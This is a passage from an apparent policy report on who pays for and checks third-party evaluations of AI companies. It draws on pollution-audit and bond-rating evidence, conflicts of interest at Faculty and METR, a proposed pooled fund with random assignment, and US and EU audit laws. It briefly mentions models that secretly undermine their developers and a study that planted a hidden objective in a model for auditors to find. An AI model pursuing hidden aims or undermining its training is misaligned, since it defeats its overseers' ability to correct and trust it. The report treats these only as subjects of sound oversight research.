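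About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports changed behaviour mainly at the plants most at risk of those penalties.

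The improvement can be attributed to the reform as a whole, because the plants that got it were chosen at random. But every plant in the reformed group got random assignment of auditors, the central pool, the repeat readings and the bonus, so the trial can't separate their effects. There is weaker evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own, since auditors in that group reported sharply higher pollution as soon as the bonus began, but something else could have changed at the same time.

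Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the difference.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency win business even when someone repeats the readings. Without repeat readings, an auditor can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. An AI company that pays into a central pool but keeps choosing its own evaluators therefore can't expect the 80% improvement.

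### Who pays for bond ratings

A change in the bond market provides more evidence about the effect of payment alone. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, but its rival Standard & Poor's did not do so for corporate bonds until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after 1974.

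When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The increases were mainly on bonds where it had the most to gain, which were those that would bring in large fees or were of lower quality. This was not an experiment, and Standard & Poor's may have changed other things that year. But a general change in the economy would have affected both agencies, so it wouldn't explain why the gap closed.

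Duflo and colleagues cite another study that found a similar pattern. It compared ratings from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### How far this carries over to AI

The evidence from Gujarat applies fairly well to chips. A second laboratory can repeat a throughput measurement, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated readings, and a reasonably large number of people can run such a test. A commissioned report such as Signal65's is close to the old Gujarat system, except that anyone can rent the same chips and check the results.

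Safety claims are different because testers have no agreed way to measure the risk that a model will undermine its developers, so a disagreement between two teams doesn't show that either is biased. There are also few qualified testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while OpenAI's first phase of embedded evaluation has four organisations, one of which, METR, also works inside Anthropic. Choosing testers at random from so short a list would change little.

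Having few testers may also help, because each has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that this gives testers better incentives, but add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator.

Access is the largest difference between auditing plants in Gujarat and evaluating AI companies. A plant that refused an audit could, in principle, be closed. An AI company can usually refuse or withdraw access, which gives an evaluator a reason to please the company even if someone else pays the fees.

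Testers can also be biased toward finding problems. The auditors in Gujarat gained nothing by exaggerating pollution, but an AI evaluator may gain from an alarming result if its donors worry about catastrophe or it needs press attention. Removing the company's money doesn't remove this incentive, so someone should recheck alarming findings as well as reassuring ones.

### Seven kinds of tester

| Tester | Who pays | Access | Skill | Main conflict | Example |
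|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm hired by the company | The company | Can be deep, by contract | Varies, can be high | Wants more work from the client | Signal65 for AMD, Faculty at Anthropic |
| Donor-funded non-profit | Foundations and individuals | Whatever the company allows | High in AI risk, but few staff | Needs to be let back in; donors have views and investments | METR |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | By agreement, or by law where there is one | High, with secret security knowledge | The government may want the industry's investment | UK AI Security Institute |
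| Industry consortium | Member companies | Members' own machines | Knows the products best | Members write the rules | MLCommons |
| Large buyer | Its purchasing budget | The product it rents or receives | Knows its own workload | Ignores harm to others, rarely publishes | Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Academics | Grants, sometimes free credits from companies | Public products and open models | Strong on method, short of computing | May want a job or a grant from the company | Stanford's HELM project, which runs many models on the same tests |
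| Insurer | Premiums | What the applicant discloses | Good at pricing common losses | May compete for clients by asking less | The German boiler inspectors who became TÜV |

Large buyers have the best incentive to test claims about chips, because they lose money if the claims are false. Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, runs acceptance tests on a new supercomputer before taking it over. But buyers usually have no reason to publish their results, and their workloads may be unusual. A consortium is better for producing figures that the whole market can use, especially if an outside laboratory reruns some of the tests.

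Buyers are weaker testers of safety claims because most of the harm from an unsafe model could fall on other people. In principle, a government institute is best placed to test because it needs neither fees nor donations, but it has to compete with AI companies for staff. Like other testers, it also depends on the companies' goodwill for access until the law gives it a right of entry.

Academics could gain the most from a change in who selects them. An open letter in March 2024 asked AI companies to let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications for access, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). This would cost very little and stop companies from picking their own evaluators.

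Insurers have an incentive to get testing right, because they pay when the tester is wrong. After a fatal explosion in 1865, more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). It grew into TÜV, a group of inspection companies that now test cars and medical devices. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to estimate the risk, and each explosion did only local damage. Insurers have no past claims to help them estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, and one could bankrupt the insurer. They are therefore more likely to become good at testing for everyday failures, such as an AI agent leaking customer data.

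### Faculty and Accenture

Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Faculty is a British AI company with about 400 staff, and the consulting group Accenture had agreed to buy it that January. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards.

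Faculty has relevant experience. CX Today's *Accenture Acquires Faculty to Scale Safe Enterprise AI* reports that Faculty had already assessed safety risks with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

A damaging report on Anthropic from Faculty could hurt Accenture's own sales, because Accenture has other business with Anthropic. The two companies have teams that bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients, and Anthropic has announced a joint product to help those clients adopt its programming tool, Claude Code.

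When Accenture's purchase of Faculty was announced, Marc Warner was to remain Faculty's chief executive and also become Accenture's chief technology officer. Nothing suggests he would interfere with a report, but Faculty's staff know what his job at Accenture involves.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Stanciuc (2026) put this contradiction in her headline, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justified paying Accenture itself by the "importance and urgency" of the work. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary arrangement, since no pooled fund existed, but Anthropic gave no date for ending it.

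Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, in building capacity for such evaluations. These figures don't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

The history of Enron suggests that Accenture's size does not protect Faculty, even though no single client matters much to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud. Koivula and Tlaie recall that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud while also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees. Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who ran the account and signed the audits depended on it.

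The comparison is limited because Andersen was Enron's only auditor, whereas Faculty is one of several evaluators at Anthropic, and METR can contradict it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can do the same work for Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic also argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the tests. This is plausible for tests of ordinary office failures, but less so for tests of whether a model secretly undermines its training.

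Accenture could reduce the conflict of interest by keeping Warner out of the evaluation, not tying the pay of Faculty's evaluators to sales of Claude, and publishing what it earns from business with Anthropic. Faculty's reports should state on the first page that Accenture also sells Anthropic's products.

### METR and AVERI

METR, by contrast, is funded by donations. In 2024 it shared a grant with the research institute RAND through the Audacious Project, which brings large donors together. In August 2026 METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months.

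Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so METR's $71 million could pay for dozens. METR also spends its money on other research, but a lack of fees clearly doesn't limit it. It could financially afford to lose any company as a partner.

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, AFP reports. But its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier post that METR was open to donations from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. That limit is very generous. If METR's funding were $71 million, about $35 million could come from people whose shares could lose value after a bad report. The rule isn't evidence that METR received anything like that amount, and METR could settle the question by publishing the share of its funding that comes from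 AI companies' staff.

The companies also help METR in kind. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. The computing that OpenAI supplied for the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was worth about $400,000, as much as a whole audit with limited assurance. METR could now afford to buy the tokens it uses for ordinary research, but it can't buy access to models that companies haven't released.

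Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's record is some evidence against a bias in Anthropic's favour. In May it rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research, and in November it found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

But this doesn't fully answer Sacks. Anthropic's leaders and METR both believe that AI could soon speed up its own development, so a finding that this has begun fits what both already thought, even though it is awkward for the company. A company that wants to be believed should also give access to some testers with other views, who might ask different questions.

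AVERI, the non-profit that supplied questions for Google's test in a secure enclave, is smaller. At its launch in January 2026, it said it had raised $7.5 million from funders including foundations, private investors and a company that sells insurance for AI products. It also reported donations from current and former non-executive employees of AI companies, so its policy on such donations seems roughly the same as METR's. The insurer has a conflict of interest too, because it would probably gain customers if audits became normal, but this conflict is milder than a developer's because an insurer loses money if the audits are poor.

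### The open letter on commercial ties

On the day Anthropic announced its choice of Faculty, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP quotes three minimum conditions. Evaluators should not be owned or governed by companies that develop the most advanced AI, should not have other significant business with them, and should not accept payment or any other reward that depends on their findings.

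METR appears to meet all three. Faculty appears to fail the second, unless Accenture's business with Anthropic is too small to count as significant. Goodfire, which works on OpenAI's training runs, is a less obvious case because Anthropic took part in its 2025 funding round. A small shareholding isn't ownership in the letter's sense, but it gives Anthropic a financial interest in a tester that has inside access to Anthropic's main rival.

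The letter allows a company to pay its evaluator as long as the fee is fixed. This is probably too weak, because an evaluator that earns no more for a favourable report can still hope that one will win it another contract. Rating agencies don't charge more for a better grade either, yet Standard & Poor's began giving higher ratings when it started charging issuers.

The companies' public positions differed from the letter mainly on conflicts of interest. OpenAI said in September that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The letter calls for evaluators to avoid business ties altogether. Readers who know about a conflict can discount a report, but they can't tell by how much. Anthropic agreed that paying evaluators directly was not a good long-term solution, but went ahead with it. Microsoft's chief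 executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

Nadella's warning points to the best objection to a strict ban on testers with business ties to AI companies. Most large consulting and technology firms do business with at least one leading AI company, so a ban would leave the work to a few non-profits with similar donors and staff. A sensible compromise would apply the letter's conditions only to whoever gives the main verdict on a company's safety. Firms with business ties could still do narrower work, such as attacking a safeguard, where others can easily confirm the faults they find.

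### A pooled levy with random assignment

In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. They do not call for assigning assessors at random, but the Gujarat trial suggests adding this, along with repeat measurements.

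Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an independent non-profit could run the fund, with both the industry and the public represented. Basing the levy on total spending on computing, owned or rented, would be fairer than basing it on capital spending, because some developers rent their computing from cloud companies instead of building it. Companies should pay at least a year in advance and get no refund, so that they can't cut off a tester's funding in the middle of a review.

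If five companies each paid $30 million a year, the fund would have $150 million a year, less than either Anthropic or Accenture expects to invest by itself. Anthropic could back up what it says about pooled money by putting a tenth of its $200 million a year into such a fund before any law requires it.

**Who assigns.** The fund would do this, in these steps:

1. It keeps a list of qualified teams for each kind of work, such as chip speed, biological risk or alignment.
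2. For each company, it removes teams that have other business with the company or whose members own its shares.
3. It draws one of the remaining teams at random, by a method that outsiders can check.
4. The company can reject one team, giving a reason such as security. If four teams were eligible and the company could reject three, it would be choosing its tester again.
5. The team stays for about three years and then has to leave.

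A single year would be too short, because a new team needs months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors, who first have to learn a client's books. Under this system, leniency no longer wins business, because each of four eligible teams has a 25% chance of the job, whatever it wrote about its last client.

A second team should repeat a random fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, and should never compete for the main assignments. If a tester skews one result, the second team has a 20% chance of checking it. If the tester skews five, the chance of checking at least one is about 67% (1 − 0.8^5).

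For chips and benchmark scores, the second team reruns the test on the same version. For judgements about risk, it gets the same evidence as the first team and writes its verdict before seeing theirs. The fund should not pay testers for agreeing, because they would then report whatever they expected the other team to say.

Whoever pays the tester could instead plant faults and see whether the tester reports them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind for auditors. AI researchers have tried something similar. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not.

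The fund could base a bonus on how many planted faults a tester finds, because the right answer is known for these faults, which is rare in this field. It would need a fair number of them, because with only ten, a tester who finds half of all faults on average would still find eight or more about 5% of the time. Someone inside the company would also have to help plant the faults, and might warn the tester.

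This arrangement could fail if the list of qualified teams is too short. If only two are eligible for alignment work at a given company, the company can stay on good terms with both. The fund would have to spend part of its early income on training new teams, perhaps at universities.

If a levy on AI companies funds the testing, the largest contributors may come to control the fund. They could do so without altering any test reports, for instance by writing eligibility rules that exclude their harshest critics. No company that pays the levy should have a vote on which testers qualify.

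A company could pay the levy and still hire a friendlier tester, then advertise that tester's report. The fund can't prevent this, but it can publish its own verdict on the same day every year, so customers know when a verdict is missing.

Testers may also hope for a job at the company they examine, which probably pays far more. A ban on moving there for a year or two would help, but it would make testers harder to recruit in a field that already has too few people.

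A voluntary fund is weakest when its tester finds a serious problem. The company can stop contributing or keep the tester away from the system in question. Even if it does neither, an honest report may change little. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were mostly those that risked losing their electricity. The fund would have no such power, but large customers could write into their contracts a right to leave without penalty if a company quits the fund or refuses the tester the fund draws by lot.

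## What the law requires and who checks the testers

Laws can require outside checks that companies could otherwise refuse or stop funding. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an outside auditor. California and New York don't require this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

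The table shows the rules as of December 2026. Several of them cover a model only if its training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, usually 10^26. None covers claims about chips.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What is tested | Who may test | What becomes public | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Compliance with the law and the company's own safety framework | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company | Summary and redacted report | 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
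| California SB 813 | Testers who want the state's designation | The tester's expertise and independence | A state agency | The agency's criteria | Criteria due by January 2028 | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law | Nothing in advance | Registered auditors only | Each auditor's registration details | 2029 | Removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general |
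| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | The company's own risk assessment | The company | Safety framework and reports | 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | The model, including by simulated attack | The company, and the European Commission if it chooses | Little; most reports go to the Commission | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
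| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Systemic risks of each model | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to limit risk | 2025 | None of its own |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal controls | An external auditor | No enforceable duty | September 2026 | None |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Large and very large developers | Compliance; for the very large, also whether their safeguards are adequate | A third party; for the very large, also a licensed organisation | Summary and redacted audit report | One year after enactment, or later | $1 million per violation per day |

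### What an Illinois audit covers

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, makes each large developer publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The company must follow its framework, and each year an auditor checks whether it has:

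1. The company hires a third party that has worked with experts on the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The company hands over all materials that the auditor reasonably needs, without redactions. It can forbid copying and note-taking and make the auditor read everything on its premises.
3. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, which also names the staff involved and their conflicts of interest.
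4. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

Because each company writes its own framework, an Illinois audit shows whether the company kept its word, not whether its risk is low. Suppose company A promises extra safeguards for any model that solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and company B sets its limit at 60%. Both release a model that solves 40%, without the safeguards. The auditor has to report a deviation at A but finds nothing wrong at B, although the two models are equally dangerous.

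That is still worth knowing, and OpenAI's four embedded assessments don't check it.

The Act gives the auditor access to "materials" but doesn't mention staff or working systems. An auditor who reads that a monitor watches every internal agent may therefore be unable to test the monitor or question the engineer who runs it. The company also makes the redactions, and they appear in the attorney general's copy too. The attorney general, who has to enforce the law, would need some other power, such as a subpoena, to see the rest.

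The Act doesn't define "financial interest" either. Goodfire could hardly audit Anthropic, which is one of its investors, but it could audit OpenAI. Accenture sells products built on Claude, and a court might have to decide whether that gives it a financial interest in Anthropic.

The fines are small enough that a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more. Bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fines. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the law, which suggests that large developers find it acceptable.

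### California's rules for testers

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate testers. One of them, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent assessments that is voluntary for developers, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as the first in the nation. By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest.

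A developer might still pay for such an audit in case someone sues over harm from an AI system. Under one clause, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

AB 1405 has more force. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws without registering first. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets these rules, among others:

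- An auditor may not take on a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This wording could catch Accenture more easily than the Illinois one.
- It may not audit anything it designed or ran for the company.
- Nobody who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months may work on the audit.
- The report must list what the auditor did not assess and any gaps in the evidence or access.

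An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

To register, an auditor only has to send in its contact details, a short description of its services and its procedures. It doesn't have to pass an examination. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct, but the law sets up no routine inspections, so a careless audit would go unnoticed if nobody complained. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead. This is sensible for independence, but it doesn't show that they can test a language model.

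### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with California's 2025 transparency law and parts of the EU AI Act because all three generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, but doesn't require an outsider to do it. Companies that sign the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, promise to also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

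The second exception was reasonable in 2025, when there were few such evaluators. It becomes harder to justify as more organisations enter the field, and the Commission should ask any company that relies on it which evaluators it approached. Companies don't have to sign. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

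On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It may have some indirect legal effect, because a company that tells customers it follows the accord but doesn't could be deceiving them.

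The most ambitious proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has two tiers, both measured over the previous three years:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, but the auditor could also see staff, records and systems.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are adequate.

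The second tier would close the gap in the Illinois law, because a company could no longer pass by setting itself an easy limit. The verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. A company 30 days late with an audit could be fined up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

But the bill asks verifiers for a judgement that nobody can yet make reliably. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Take a model with expected benefits of $5 billion and a possible disaster that would cost $1 trillion:

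- if the chance of the disaster is 0.1%, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes
- if the chance is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model fails

Two competent teams could easily differ by a factor of ten on such a probability.

A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a remedy that the company failed to carry out. This discourages leniency, but it may also lead verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it hard for the government to pick out the serious ones.

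The bill had made little progress by December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees in July. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a new version on 19 November that would preserve stricter state laws, but the full text had not been released by the end of the month.

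If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democrats' leadership, is drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

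### What governments test themselves

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of a government department and is not a regulator. AI companies voluntarily let it test models before release, but it can't demand a model, fine a company or stop a release. It can use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks, which private testers mostly lack.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements. It needed no agreement to test DeepSeek's models, because their weights are public. Since the department also promotes American industry, an outside tester should rerun any comparison in which CAISI finds American models ahead.

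CAISI exists by decision of the Commerce Secretary, and the June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have put it into law, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that, in the same week as the draft, Trump signed an executive order that pointed towards more oversight of the most powerful models. An executive order can give CAISI more work, but the next president can cancel the order.

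Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse access. The Act allows these evaluations only when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it complies or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, so they are not a routine test before every release.

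### How other fields check their testers

Laboratories that test food, toys or electrical equipment can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard. An accreditation body sends experts to examine the laboratory's methods, instruments and records and watch its staff at work. The body accredits the laboratory only for particular tests, so approval to measure lead in paint doesn't cover measuring it in water. It sends experts back regularly and can suspend the accreditation.

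The laboratory also has to show that its results agree with other laboratories'. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to several of them and calculates a score for each:

- z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) ÷ expected spread

A z-score above 3 or below -3 usually counts as a failure. Suppose five AI evaluators run the same hacking tasks on the same model and report success rates of 41, 44, 45, 46 and 60%. If the accepted value is 45% and the expected spread is 4 points, the last evaluator fails with a z-score of (60 − 45) / 4 = 3.75.

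For AI, this could give the wrong result, because the evaluator with 60% may have the best harness and the other four may have underestimated the model. A fair proficiency test would either give every evaluator the same harness, which tests only how carefully they work, or use a model with known planted abilities, which also tests their skill. Chip tests have less of this problem because a laboratory can calibrate a power meter and a clock, so accreditation for throughput and power measurements could start soon.

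After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee financial auditors. The board registers the firms that audit companies listed in the US and writes the standards for their work. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and the others at least every three years. Inspectors check the files of finished audits to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing these companies.

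In 2024, inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 39% of the audits inspected. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Still, these failures occurred in a field with detailed standards, licensed staff and many decades of practice. AI evaluators have had no comparable inspection, so nobody knows their error rate.

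| Safeguard | Accredited laboratories | Auditors of listed companies | AI testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written standards for the test | Yes, for each accredited test | Yes | For chip benchmarks; hardly any for safety |
| Proof of competence in advance | Experts watch the tests | Professional examinations and licences | None |
| Someone rechecks finished work | Proficiency tests | PCAOB inspections | Rival vendors in MLPerf; nobody routinely for safety |
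| Rules on conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes, in detail | Illinois from 2028, California from 2029 |
| Someone can stop a bad tester | The accreditation body | The PCAOB and the courts | California, from 2029 |

The missing recheck matters most. The Gujarat reform relied partly on repeat readings, and neither Illinois nor California has anything like them.

### False claims under ordinary law

Companies that exaggerate already risk breaking general laws against deception. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. The FTC therefore doesn't always have to prove that a claim is false. It can be enough to show that the company lacked such evidence.

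In April 2025, the FTC used this power against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing showed that the tool was 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. Workado had said it developed the tool using a wide range of writing, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic text.

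A customer could have noticed the difference between 98% and 53% accuracy by testing the tool on 50 texts. At 98%, it would get about one wrong and almost never ten, while at 53% it would get about 23 wrong.

Workado settled and paid no fine. The order, which became final that August, bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence and write to its customers. The case is a useful precedent because the FTC compared an advertised benchmark figure with an independent test, and the same reasoning would apply to a model's score or a chip's speed.

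Computer buyers in a California class action accused Intel of manipulating benchmarks to make its Pentium 4 look faster than AMD's chips. Intel denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2014 to pay $15 to each eligible buyer who claimed it and $4 million to charity. The buyers had bought their computers between 2000 and 2002, more than a decade before the settlement.

Consumer law applies less to Jalapeño because OpenAI doesn't sell it. But American securities law forbids companies, including private ones, from misleading investors about anything important to their decision to buy shares. If a company puts a false figure in the document it files for a public share offering, buyers can sue without proving that it meant to deceive them.

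The Securities and Exchange Commission has applied these rules to AI. In January 2025, it found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about a product that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the product removed the need for human order-takers, but the vast majority of orders needed human help.

A claim such as "the risk is very low" is harder to challenge because it is an opinion. But the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a share-offering document can mislead if the company omits important facts about the basis for that opinion. If a company wrote in such a document that its experts had ruled out a danger, it might have to add that the experts were 16 employees answering a survey. The Illinois Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable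 and made in good faith.

Ordinary law works only after someone has run a test and found a gap between a company's claim and the result, so it depends on independent testers for evidence. It punishes false numbers about products on sale reasonably well, but it protects poorly against a catastrophe because a lawsuit afterwards would not undo the harm.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for requiring audits by law is that a company with something to hide won't volunteer for them. Audits are currently voluntary, so the companies that admit outsiders bear the cost and embarrassment while their rivals can decline. A law applies to all of them and stops a company from ending the audits after a bad report.

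Opponents point to the cost. The Washington Examiner quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Most of the sum is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so it is almost no help in judging the cost of auditing a few developers.

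A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois law 0.2% of its revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, three annual audits could take 6% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer, but only 0.3% of what it spends on AI development. Staff would also spend time working with the auditors, which might cost the company more than the fee. Even so, cost is a weak objection for companies of this size.

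AI safety auditing lacks mature standards. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for AI safety. AB 1405 requires recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Without a standard, an auditor may fall back on what is easy to check, such as whether a document exists.

King replies in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the law should license competent organisations and let their methods change with the technology, rather than fix technical standards in statute. That is probably right for tests of dangerous abilities, which go out of date within months, but this approach shifts the difficulty to the official who grants the licences. The bill would give that official 180 days to write the rules, while California has allowed its agency more than a year for a similar task. Auditors develop standards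 largely by doing audits and comparing notes, so waiting for standards to mature first is not a good alternative.

An audit can also create false confidence. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone that regulators had not approved, and hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. The certification company TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and regularly visited its factory, but did not uncover the fraud. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers like this had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the products. An Illinois auditor who reads documents on the company's premises could be fooled in much the same way.

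Supporters can rightly answer that customers who rely on the company's word alone are already overconfident, but a signed audit report will persuade people whom the company's own statement would not. It would help if the auditor stated on the first page that the audit covers compliance with the company's own framework and not the safety of its models. Illinois could also let auditors test systems and question staff, as the FRONTIER Act would.

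Compulsory audits might also make voluntary ones worse. METR's access at Anthropic goes far beyond what Illinois requires, and a company could decide that the legal minimum is enough. But Illinois allows deeper audits, and customers and insurers can keep asking for them.

On balance, the Illinois audit is worth having, mainly because it is cheap and will show which companies break their own rules. The most useful addition would be to have a second team repeat some of the audits. If the law covers ten developers, repeating a random fifth, as in Gujarat, would add only two audits a year.
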